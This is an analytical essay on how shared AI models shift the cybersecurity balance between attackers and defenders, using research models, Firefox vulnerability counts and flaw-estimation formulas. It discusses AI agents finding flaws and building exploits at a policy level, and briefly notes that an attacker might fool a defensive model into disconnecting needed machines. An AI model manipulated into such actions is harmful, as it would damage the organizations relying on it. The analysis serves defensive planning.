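If defense means only patching a flaw, defenders succeeded 54 percent of the time and attackers 28 percent, a difference unlikely to be chance. If defenders must also keep the services running, or both keep them running and keep every attacker out, their success rate falls below the attackers', but chance could explain the gap. Balassone and colleagues treat this as near parity and as evidence against an inherent advantage for attackers. However, so few matches provide only weak evidence of parity. Under the strictest definition, the results are compatible with anything from a small lead for defenders to a lead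 of 30 percentage points for attackers.

The comparison also raises the standard for defenders but not for attackers, who succeed as soon as they get in. If attackers had to capture a user's flag, their success rate would be 13 percent, slightly below the defenders' rate on their strictest test. A defender fails that test if it patches nothing, even when no attacker gets in, and 33 of the 46 attacks never got into the machine.

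Of the 25 defenders that patched a flaw, 11 kept their services fully available, which may be the most useful result for an estimate. The agents frequently changed settings unrelated to a flaw, which a hospital can't tolerate on a machine that holds patient records. The attackers' results fell from 13 to 6 to 1 as they moved along the chain, although the 15-minute limit probably cut some attacks short.

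The equal conditions favored defense because the defending agent worked directly on the only machine that needed the fix, so a patch took effect at once. Nobody had to approve the patch, test it on another machine, wait for a maintenance outage or distribute it to thousands of customers running the same program. If each patch had taken 35 days, as it did at the hospital in the earlier example, none would have arrived before the match ended, and the last three rows of the table would all be zero. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that real organizations face such delays and recommend adding them gradually to future tests.

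The rates are out of date because Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, is much weaker than the models of late 2026. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. A new version of the experiment would need stronger models on both sides, a longer match and a realistic delay before each patch took effect.

### Which older arguments change

Many other arguments about who has the advantage also rest on cost, speed or attention, so shared automation affects them too. Lohn examines how AI would change nine arguments for each side. The ones below matter most when both sides have the same models. The effects are judgments based on Lohn's analysis, since nobody has measured most of them.

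| Argument | Favors | Likely effect of shared automation |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need only one success | Attack | Stronger, because attempts become cheap |
| Defense has more bureaucracy | Attack | Stronger wherever approval is the slowest step |
| Defense requires reliability | Attack | Weaker if models can test patches well |
| Targets are easier to find than attackers | Attack | Weaker, because more attacks leave more traces |
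| Attacks take time | Defense | Weaker, because preparation becomes faster |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Defense | Stronger, especially for small organizations |
| Defenders can supply their own computing power | Defense | Stronger once an attacker is inside the network |
| Defenders decide how their systems are built | Defense | Stronger if small organizations get expert help |
| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Defense | Weaker where AI replaces manual backups |

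The argument from time can weaken even if AI speeds up defense more than attack. An operation that takes days to prepare instead of months gives less warning, and a government could start preparing it after a crisis has begun. However, one slow part is still enough to delay the whole campaign.

Computing power helps defenders because an intruder has to avoid detection. The hospital can run a large model on its own servers to search a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder inside the network can't easily do the same, because heavy computing on the hospital's machines, or sending a gigabyte out of the network, might set off an alarm. The intruder has to use a small model or send little data to a large one. Attackers who study open-source programs on their own machines don't face this limit.

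Of these problems, bureaucracy is the hardest for better models to fix, because it concerns who may decide. An organization can still shorten the wait by approving each new version of an accepted product in advance, or by letting security staff disconnect a suspicious machine without asking a manager. Both choices carry risks. An attacker who fools a defensive model might get it to disconnect machines the hospital needs.

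Defenders can also deliberately slow attackers down. Login pages already do this when they lock after several wrong passwords. Lohn suggests that systems could pause large file transfers or mass encryption, the step that makes ransomware work, until a person approves them. CSET, the Georgetown University center that employs Lohn, concludes in its summary of the work that such delays could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. CSET considers this far from guaranteed, and it depends on AI doing defensive work reliably and on defenders keeping up as models find new flaws faster.

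Suppose the hospital adds one such pause to the five steps in the earlier example, and half of all tries at the pause succeed while the staff notice 40 percent. The stealthier attacker's chance of reaching the records falls from 55 percent to 31 percent. However, the hospital's own staff also have to wait whenever they move a large file.

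## Work out what happens when both sides speed up equally

A forced pause delays an intruder however good the intruder's AI model is, but most other steps get shorter for both attackers and defenders as AI models improve. If every step on both sides took half as long, one might expect the same side to win, only sooner. In several mathematical models of the contest, whether that holds depends mainly on which steps keep their old speed.

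### When both sides search the same program

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more, and they treat better search tools as a form of investment. In their software example, a program contains F flaws. The attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and a flaw becomes a zero-day if only the attacker finds it. Until one side has found everything,

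expected zero-days = A × (F − D) / F

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed.

Suppose the document company's program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100. The defender has missed 90 percent of the flaws, so about 90 of the 100 the attacker found are zero-days. If better models let each side find 200, the attacker has 160 zero-days. The number peaks at 250, when each side finds 500, then falls to 160 when each finds 800 and to zero when both find everything. Doubling the number of flaws each side finds therefore helps the attacker if each had found less than a third of the total, and helps the defender if each had found more.

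The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ground invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps where an attacker can concentrate, but a large enough one can cover the whole border. They don't expect this to happen everywhere. If an attacker fires ten missiles at a ship, and the ship fires ten interceptors that each hit 80 percent of the time, two missiles get through on average. With 100 on each side, 20 get through. More investment by both sides keeps helping the attacker because the ship probably can't fill the sky with interceptors, whereas a software company could in principle find every flaw.

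The software calculation assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that the number found rises in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern still holds if the two sides tend to find the same flaws or if extra effort brings diminishing returns. Such overlap, which may be large when both sides use the same model, favors the defender.

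New flaws are a bigger problem for the calculation, because the defender may never finish. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) assumes that programmers keep adding flaws and that the defender can repair only a limited number at a time. The backlog of found but unrepaired flaws stays under control in the long run only if real flaws reach the repair team more slowly than it can fix them. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 hidden flaws and programmers add two more each week. Each week the company finds 0.2 percent of the hidden flaws and can repair five. It finds two a week, so it has no backlog. If a model makes discovery five times faster, the company finds ten in the first week, and the backlog grows for almost two years, to about 200 flaws. It then shrinks, because the company has found most of the old flaws and few new ones arrive.

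Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems with discovery eight times faster than before. Doubling repair capacity left a lower risk score (0.66) than weakening the connections between systems (0.83). Faghani claims in the abstract that weakening connections can work better in networks with a few central hubs, but it did worse in this simulation, which used such a network. The numbers in the simulation are assumptions, so the ranking could differ for a real company.

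Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. That would be true if the fix reached every customer at once. Let q be the share of customers who still lack the fix when the attacker strikes. If each side finds x flaws, the number that the attacker can use against an average customer is

x × [1 − (1 − q) × x / F]

For the program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

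| Flaws each side finds | Everyone has the fixes | 30% lack them | 60% lack them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| 200 | 160 | 172 | 184 |
| 500 | 250 | 325 | 400 |
| 800 | 160 | 352 | 544 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 600 |

In the last column, more searching always helps the attacker. This happens whenever at least half the customers lack the fixes, so slow institutions may never reach the later phase that favors defense.

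Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, also object that arguments about equal growth presume defenders respond to a growing threat by investing more. Large technology companies do, but many other firms run old software, understaff their security teams and spend heavily only after a successful attack. Giving these firms and their attackers the same models may speed up only the attackers.

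### When the two sides race to finish

The search model doesn't track time, so it can't show which side finishes first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race that lasts 48 weeks and involves up to three flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which one customer in nine installs each week. The attacker builds an exploit from a flaw it finds itself or from the released patch. Once it has an exploit, the attacker can do damage every week, in proportion to the share of customers who still lack the patch.

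Each side attempts one step a week on one flaw. The step's chance of success depends on which AI model the side uses. Landolt and colleagues work backward from the final week to find each side's best strategy, then compare the results when both sides use the same model, for five models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview.

Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. It barely changes the defender's result, which goes from −13.79 to −13.22. (A loss of one is the damage from one exploit used for a week when nobody has the patch, and the defender also pays a small cost for each action.) Landolt and colleagues explain this by the defender's longer list of steps, which they say lets the attacker finish first. Their own estimates support that only for the newer models. The average time to finish a step is one divided by its weekly chance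 of success, so the average times for a single flaw are roughly:

| Model on both sides | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

The order changed because the models improved more at some steps than at others. The defender's longer list of steps can't explain the change alone, since it was longer all along. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of building an exploit rises 6.5-fold, while the chance of successfully testing a patch rises about threefold. The attacker's work therefore speeds up more, even though both sides have equal access to the models. Installation takes nine weeks with either model, which is a fifth of the defender's total time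 with GPT-4o and almost half with Mythos Preview.

These weekly chances are the weakest part of the model because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and to estimate the chances from published test results. The estimates for building an exploit with Mythos Preview averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.08. That spread is more than enough to account for a one-week difference in the table. Because the same language model played all five experts, their estimates may also share errors that the spread doesn't reveal. Errors in the estimates for writing and testing patches would change the results most.

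### What a head start changes

Suppose the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker remains on Opus 4.6. The defender's result improves from −13.22 to −9.47, a 28 percent smaller loss, and the attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The defender can often release the patch, and some customers can install it, before the attacker has an exploit. Withholding the new model from both sides would not give the defender this head start.

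A temporary head start provides most of this benefit. With two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best length is 24 weeks, which improves the result by 3.48 compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Project Glasswing's head start was a little shorter, at between four and five months.

The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken as a target, though, because the best head start is only 12 weeks when there is just one flaw. Both figures also depend on how much each week of delay costs the company that built the model. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that cost, so they tried a range and chose a value for which the best head start was neither zero nor the whole race.

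They also repeated the calculation 150 times for each new model, drawing the weekly chances at random from around the experts' estimates. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. This is unsurprising, because the attacker's gain in this game is always the defender's loss, so slowing the attacker can't hurt the defender. The calculation was bound to favor a head start if delay had a small enough downside. It also estimates the size of the benefit, but that estimate depends on the language model's numbers.

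Another assumption is that the defender can see everything the attacker has done, including which flaws it has found and how far each exploit has progressed. A real company usually learns this after an attack, if at all. Landolt and colleagues reply that the assumption makes the defender too strong in every scenario and so can't explain why the head start helps. They seem right that it helps, but the size of the benefit could still change, because a company that can't see the attacker might spend much of its head start on flaws nobody was about to use. The model also has only one defender, one attacker and no rival AI companies, so it doesn't cover a head start that ends early because another company releases a similar AI.

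### When attackers attract more attackers

A working exploit tends to attract more attackers, as criminals copy it, sell it or hear that it is profitable. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* accounts for these extra attackers in the race between attack and defense. The example below uses invented weekly rates.

| Rate | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | New flaws that appear in the company's software | 1 |
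| δ | Rate at which the company discovers each hidden flaw | 0.5 |
| μ | Flaws the company can patch | 2 |
| λ | New attackers that each active attacker draws in | 0.9 |
| θ | Rate at which each attacker uses the exploit once and leaves | 0.6 |
| λ0 | Attackers who arrive at each flaw on their own | 0.1 |

A flaw stays hidden from the company for 1/δ, or two weeks, on average. It then joins a queue for patching. Writing one patch takes half a week, but the flaw also has to wait for those ahead of it. By the standard result for such a queue, the wait and the patching together take 1/(μ − γ) on average, here one week. Meanwhile, the number of attackers on the flaw grows at the rate κ = λ − θ = 0.3, or about 35 percent a week.

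The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both δ and μ − γ are greater than κ. The chance that a flaw is still hidden after t weeks shrinks in proportion to e^(−δt), while the number of attackers on it grows in proportion to e^(κt). If κ is larger than δ, the number of attackers on long-hidden flaws grows faster than such flaws become rare. A few very old flaws then push the average up without limit, even if most flaws attract no attackers. The same happens with flaws waiting in the queue if κ is larger than μ − γ.

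Writing r for μ − γ, the paper's formula for the expected number of exploits per flaw can be rearranged as

θλ0 × [r² + rδ + δ² − κ(r + δ)] / [rδ(r − κ)(δ − κ)]

With the rates above, this is 0.06 × 1.30 / 0.07, or about 1.1 exploits per flaw.

Doubling the speed of discovery, patching and the spread among attackers (δ, μ and λ), while leaving the other rates alone, raises discovery to 1 per week and μ − γ to 3. It also raises κ to 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, four times its original value, because attackers draw in others twice as fast but still leave at the old rate. Since κ is now greater than the discovery rate, the expected number of exploits has no limit. In this example, that happens once the three rates reach 1.5 times their original values.

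The result is very different if other steps speed up too:

| Rates that double | κ | δ | μ − γ | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Discovery and patching | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Discovery, patching and λ | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | No limit |
| All except new flaws | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.88 |
| All except new flaws and patching | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 |
| All six | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

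The last row doubles all six rates, and the count stays the same. Multiplying them all by any other number would also leave it unchanged, because the top and bottom of the formula are each a product of four rates, so the common factor cancels. The count can change only if some steps speed up more than others.

Even when both sides speed up equally, the harm per year can rise. If new flaws appear twice as often and each still attracts 1.1 exploits, attackers carry out twice as many exploits each week. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a simpler model. Speeding up everything fourfold left the distribution of open flaws unchanged, and attackers still exploited about 41 percent of all flaws, but the number of exploits per unit of time rose from 2.06 to 8.24. When patching stayed at its old speed, the rate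 rose to 13.23, and attackers exploited 66 percent of the flaws.

The numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* starts much closer to the limit. Attacker growth is 0.15, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for μ − γ, and the expected count is 34 exploits per flaw. The paper then doubles δ, μ, λ and λ0 but leaves γ and θ unchanged. This raises μ − γ sixfold, to 1.20, because no new flaws arrive to use up the extra patching capacity. Discovery replaces patching as the bottleneck because it reaches only 0.50, while attacker growth reaches 0.55, so the count again has no limit.

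Smaller speed-ups help the defender in that example. If the same four rates rise by 20 percent, the formula gives about 18 exploits per flaw instead of 34. At 50 percent the count returns to about 34, and at 67 percent or more it has no limit. Equal improvement here favors defense first and attack later, the reverse of what Garfinkel and Dafoe found. Which order occurs depends on what the model holds fixed.

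### How much depends on the growing crowd

An infinite average is a warning that something in the model has gone too far, since there are only so many attackers and victims. In the first example, doubling δ, μ and λ actually shortens a flaw's average life from 3 weeks to 1.3. A flaw that lasts exactly that long attracts 0.10 exploits, down from 0.37. All the added harm comes from the few flaws that last much longer, as becomes clear when the count stops at a certain age:

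| Exploits counted during a flaw's first | Before the speed-up | After δ, μ and λ double |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 10 weeks | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 20 weeks | 1.1 | 20 |
| 30 weeks | 1.1 | 150 |

So for an estimate, it matters a great deal whether a crowd can keep growing for five weeks or for thirty.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* also models attackers who lose interest. Each attacker's ability to attract others fades at a rate β from the moment the first attacker discovers the flaw. The number of attackers grows and then shrinks, and the expected number of exploits is always finite. With the rates from the first example, and interest that halves about every seven weeks (β = 0.1), doubling δ, μ and λ lowers the expected number of exploits slightly, from 0.48 to 0.41. If interest takes about 14 weeks to halve, the same doubling raises it from 0.58 to 0.70. Fading interest can therefore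 change which side gains. The paper doesn't measure how quickly real attackers lose interest, and its simulations check the algebra rather than how attackers behave.

The assumption that each attacker uses an exploit once and leaves is also doubtful. A ransomware group with a working exploit is more likely to attack another hospital than to stop. The assumption also has the odd effect that faster attackers can do less harm, because they leave before attracting others. Raising θ from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first example lowers the count from 1.1 to 0.7. If attackers never left, κ would equal λ, or 0.9, and the count would have no limit even before the speed-up.

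Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. In the model, attacks don't help the company discover a flaw, although in practice break-ins often reveal it. If each break-in had a 5 percent chance of alerting the company, attackers would manage at most 20 on average before the company knew. The company in the model also patches flaws in the order it discovers them, whereas a sensible company would patch flaws under heavy attack first.

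The model also probably understates how many flaws last a very long time. Yun and colleagues examined records of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found far more very long repair times than a model of this kind predicts. If delays like these continued without limit and the number of attackers grew exponentially, the expected number of exploits would be infinite for any κ above zero. Faster discovery and patching would make the average finite only if they also removed the extreme delays. A realistic estimate therefore needs to limit the number of attackers and account for the longest delays as well as the average one.

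### Speeding up the right step

If the company can't slow the attackers, it may be able to shift effort between its own steps. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* proves that, when δ and μ have a fixed total, the best division makes δ equal to μ − γ. After the doubling in the first example, the company discovers each flaw at a rate of 1 and patches four flaws a week. Moving a quarter of the patching capacity to discovery would make the rates 2 and 3. The expected number of exploits per flaw, which had no limit before the move, would fall to 0.17. Engineers can't switch between the two jobs this neatly, but models that can do both should make it easier.

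The company can't use this method on a step that someone else controls. The model has a single defender, and a flaw disappears everywhere as soon as that defender patches it. Suppose the hospital's installation times average 35 days, as in the earlier example, and vary as widely as the model's other delays. They then add a third step with a rate of 0.2 per week. That rate also has to exceed κ, which was 0.3 in the first example before anything sped up. The average for that hospital therefore has no limit from the start, and the company can't change that by discovering or patching flaws faster.

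If few customers need the rare file format, the company could also remove the code for it. Defenders would then no longer have to race attackers over flaws in that code. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) similarly finds, in a model where both sides keep improving, that deleting a dangerous capability protects against every later attacker, while detection has to keep up with each new one. The hospital would still need to install the version without the code, but only once.

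## Estimate whether the flaws run out

The document company could try to end the race by finding and fixing every flaw in the program instead of deleting code. If a program has a limited number of findable flaws and the defender searches first, attackers who search later find nothing. This is the main argument that AI can reverse the defender's dilemma. Whether it holds in a given field depends on how many flaws there are and whether defenders remove them faster than new code adds them.

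### The argument that defenders can finish

Google adopted the reversal as a goal in February 2024, when *How AI can strengthen digital security* announced the company's AI Cyber Defense Initiative, but the models of the time weren't ready. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on high-risk code and got too many false alarms to use them on a large scale.

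Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warned that AI could tip the balance completely toward attackers, but they also sketched four overlapping phases in which defenders might catch up. First, AI makes finding flaws easy enough for far more people to do it. Second, organizations make the search a permanent operation, which the paper calls VulnOps. Third, software companies build the search into their normal work and fix flaws before release. Fourth, customers find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor. Adkins and colleagues call all of this speculation.

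The third phase matters most to whether the flaws run out, because attackers can't use a flaw that never reaches a customer. The fourth would let the hospital write its own patch for the document program. But the hospital would have to make sure the patch was correct and worked with its other software, and it might be liable if something broke.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 21, 2026) makes the strongest claim that defenders can find every flaw. Firefox 150, released that week, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Before such models, fuzzing found some flaws easily, but only human experts, who are scarce, could find the rest. That favored attackers, who could spend months of expert time on a single flaw, while Mozilla couldn't put the same effort into every part of the browser. A model that finds whatever an expert can find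 lets Mozilla find those flaws without so much expert time. Mozilla also argues that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, which limits how complex its flaws can be. It concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders can finally find them all.

The number of flaws is finite, but it could be 500 or 50,000. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, as long as they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

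Defenders may not have to find every flaw. Firefox runs each website inside a sandbox, a barrier that separates it from the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the page and another to escape the sandbox. Suppose there are 20 flaws of the first kind and ten of the second, and any pair works together. The attacker has 200 possible pairs. If Mozilla fixes half the flaws of each kind, 50 pairs remain. If it fixes all ten sandbox escapes, no pairs remain, even with the other 20 flaws unfixed. This helps only with software that has such layers, and a program for opening scanned documents may have none.

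### What later scans of Firefox found

If searching uses up the flaws, a second search with the same model and the same budget should find fewer. Suppose Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws, ran Mythos Preview on the same code again and found 50 more. That is 18 percent as many as the first run found, which suggests that each run catches about 82 percent of the remaining flaws the model can find. About 11 of them would be left after the second run. If the second run found another 271, there would be no sign that the flaws were running out.

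The public figures for Firefox are less tidy. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the first large search, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks. Mythos Preview searched in April, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) describes a later search by OpenAI's newer security model. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) give totals for the fall.

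| When in 2026 | What the figure counts | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| February | Found by Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 |
| April | Found by Claude Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | 271, of which 180 high-severity |
| April | All fixes that month, from any source | 423 |
| September 30 | Flaws Mozilla listed | 76 |
| October | All fixes in Firefox 159 | 167 |
| November | Found by GPT-6 Cyber | 81, all high-severity |

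The best comparison is between the numbers of high-severity flaws that single models found, which were 180 in April and 81 in November. The number fell 55 percent even though the November model was newer, as one would expect if Mozilla had already removed many of the flaws that such models can find. But OpenAI may have searched less of the browser, and 81 serious flaws is a lot for a program that Mozilla had been scanning with leading models since February.

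Some of the 81 may be old flaws that earlier models missed. If so, each stronger model finds more old flaws, and defenders have to search again whenever such a model appears. Others may be in code written after April. The date each flaw entered the code would show how many of the 81 each explanation accounts for.

A stronger model can also show that known flaws are more severe than people had thought. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber did this for 30 known Firefox issues. A company that has found every flaw but put off fixing the minor ones may therefore have to rank them again.

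The totals for whole releases are weaker evidence. TecStudio credits all 167 fixes in Firefox 159 to OpenAI's tools, but OpenAI claims only 81 newly found flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of public vulnerability records don't reliably measure security. Mozilla used to group flaws that its own staff found, so three records covered 316 flaws in Firefox 150. It now publishes a separate notice for each flaw. Since September it has also released new versions more often, which spreads the fixes over more releases.

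Even so, Mozilla's security work clearly hadn't returned to its old level by the fall. On a single day in September it listed 76 security flaws, more than the roughly 20 to 30 it fixed each month throughout 2025. Braun and Kerschbaumer also write that many recent releases contained more security fixes. Mozilla had said in May that it hadn't yet worked through all the old flaws.

The failed attempts are better evidence that some kinds of flaw run out. In earlier years, outside researchers escaped the sandbox several times with variations on one trick. Mozilla then changed the browser's design to block the trick everywhere, instead of fixing each case. When Mozilla read the models' logs in 2026, it saw that the models had tried the trick many times and failed.

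### The older dispute about depletion

Researchers were already arguing about whether searching uses up flaws in the early 2000s. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, took 1,391 flaws in widely used software from a 2003 database and looked for a decline. Suppose a release starts with N flaws, all equally likely to be the next one found. The number found each month should then fall along the curve

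finds per month = (N / θ) × e^(−t/θ)

where t is the age of the release in months and θ is the average time a flaw stays hidden. If the finds stay level for years instead, the stock is probably so large that searching barely reduces it.

Rescorla couldn't rule out that flaws were being found at a constant rate. Four releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, showed no reliable decline in that rate. Rescorla then grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and the rate clearly declined only for the 1999 group. For all the flaws together, θ was 48.6 months, which means half of them would be found in about 2.8 years. This estimate overstates the speed of depletion, because the newest programs hadn't existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them.

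Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked more closely at a single program, tracing reported flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, over 7.5 years and 15 versions. About 61 percent of the final code had been there, unchanged, since the study began, and 62 percent of the reported flaws dated from before the study. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer of these old flaws over time. But the decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

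The two studies differ on whether flaws run out, but the depletion they do report happens at a similar pace. If AI found the same flaws ten times faster, the median time to find one would fall from 2.6 years to about three months. A company could then fix most of them between two major releases.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure by 2020. Yet in 2026, AI models helped Mozilla find hundreds more flaws in Firefox, including one 15 years old and another 20 years old. The earlier improvement was probably real, but it covered only flaws that people and fuzzing could find with reasonable effort.

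A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking for flaws. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and found that the number of people contributing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. You therefore can't tell from the number of fixes alone whether fewer flaws remain or fewer people are working on them. Effort is easier to hold constant with AI models, because a company can run the same model with the same budget every month.

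### Estimate the total from two searches

A company can compare the results of two searches to estimate how many flaws there are, without waiting for a trend. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in the document program, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The second team found 50 of the first team's 200, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the program, its 100 finds imply a total of 400:

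estimated total = first search × second search / shared flaws = 200 × 100 / 50 = 400

The two teams found 250 different flaws between them, leaving about 150 of the estimated 400 unseen. Allowing for chance, the total could be from about 330 to 460, with 80 to 210 unseen. If the teams had shared only five flaws, the estimated total would be 4,000, and the company would have little hope of finishing soon.

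The formula works only if both teams search the same code and one team's finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. Real searches often break the second condition. Mozilla, for example, points its models at particular files. If two teams choose different files, they will find few of the same flaws even when the program has few flaws, and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws.

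The estimate also needs enough shared flaws to be reliable. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) describes a test by Davi Ottenheimer, a security consultant who thinks the danger of Mythos Preview is mostly marketing. He used two cheaper Claude models to find eight flaws in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of the flaws matched ones Mythos Preview had found. That is a 25 percent overlap, but with so few flaws the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. The test does suggest that a company can start searching without the most powerful model.

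### How often two sides find the same flaw

Two studies measured rediscovery when people did most of the searching. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. Within a year, outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws behind them. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers and other software. Within a year, 15 to 20 percent of them had at least two independent discoverers.

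The studies cover different kinds of flaw. Many of the flaws reported to software companies are easy to find, whereas a skilled group's secret collection contains flaws that others have missed. The lower rate is probably the better guide to how quickly defenders without AI would have removed a skilled attacker's best flaws.

The rate matters because a published fix also helps attackers target customers who haven't installed it. In Rescorla's calculation, fixing a released program reduces the expected harm only if

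p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Here p is the chance that attackers would eventually find the flaw themselves. Private harm is the damage they would do before anyone else knew about it, and public harm is the damage after the flaw and its fix become public. Using the measured rates as rough values for p gives these thresholds:

| Chance that attackers find the flaw | Fixing it pays if private harm is more than |
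|---|---|
| 5.7% | 16.5 times the public harm |
| 15% | 5.7 times the public harm |
| 20% | 4 times the public harm |
| 80% | a quarter of the public harm |

The first three rows strongly favor leaving flaws alone. Thor Lancelot Simon objected in a 2004 mailing-list exchange that, in practice, people who look for flaws tend to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. The calculation also assumes that attackers don't already have the flaw. If they do, a fix starts reducing harm at once.

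The last row shows what may change when both sides use the same AI model. If attackers would find 80 percent of the flaws that defenders find, fixing them is worthwhile even when secret attacks would do much less damage than the attacks that follow the fix. A flaw that the company catches before release causes no public harm.

### When both sides use the same model

Two runs of one model overlap more than two human teams would, because the model tends to succeed and fail on the same kinds of flaw. Suppose the document program has 1,000 flaws. The company's model can recognize 250 of them, and each run finds 80 percent of those. Two runs find 200 flaws each and share 160, so the formula gives a total of 250. The two runs together have found 240, so the company believes that ten flaws remain when there are 760.

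The same overlap makes the company's fixes much more useful against an attacker with the same model. The table shows how many flaws each kind of attacker finds that the company hasn't fixed:

| Attacker's search | Company runs its model once | Company runs it twice |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the same model | 40 | 8 |
| A different method that finds 200 of the 1,000 at random | 160 | 152 |
| A stronger model that also recognizes half of the other 750 | 340 | 308 |

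One more run removes most of the flaws the first attacker could use but hardly affects the other two. So the company can fix nearly all the flaws that attackers with the same model could find and still be exposed to attackers with a better one. Getting each stronger model before attackers do lets the company fix the additional flaws it finds first.

Nobody has measured this overlap well for leading models, so the 80 percent is only an example. The company can measure it by running its own model and the best open-weight model several times each on the same code. If the two models find very different flaws, the company's fixes will remove few of the flaws an attacker would find with the open-weight model. The company should also base its estimate of how many flaws remain on two searches that are as different as possible, such as one by a model and one by human experts.

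The company can also use the 100 flaws it planted for comparing models to estimate how many real flaws the program has. If its model finds 70 of the planted flaws, along with 210 real ones, the program probably has about 300 real flaws. This works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the company asks the same model to invent them, it may get only the kinds of flaw that the model can already find.

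### New code refills the stock

Even a complete search covers only the code that exists when it runs. Ozment and Schechter found up to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines of code added or changed in each new OpenBSD version. At that rate, a million new lines would bring 33 reported flaws, and more would come to light later. Shi and colleagues found that both programs they studied had become more secure, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

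If programmers keep adding code, the number of hidden flaws settles at a level that depends on how many reach customers and how fast the company finds them:

hidden flaws in the long run = new flaws per year × share that escapes checks before release / share of hidden flaws found per year

Suppose the document company adds 100 flaws a year, has no checks before release and finds hidden flaws at a rate of 50 percent a year. The number of hidden flaws levels off at 200. If the company uses a model to catch 80 percent before release, the number falls to 40. But if AI also lets the company write five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the number returns to 200. To keep it at 40, the company has to catch 96 percent before release or write code with a fifth as many flaws per line.

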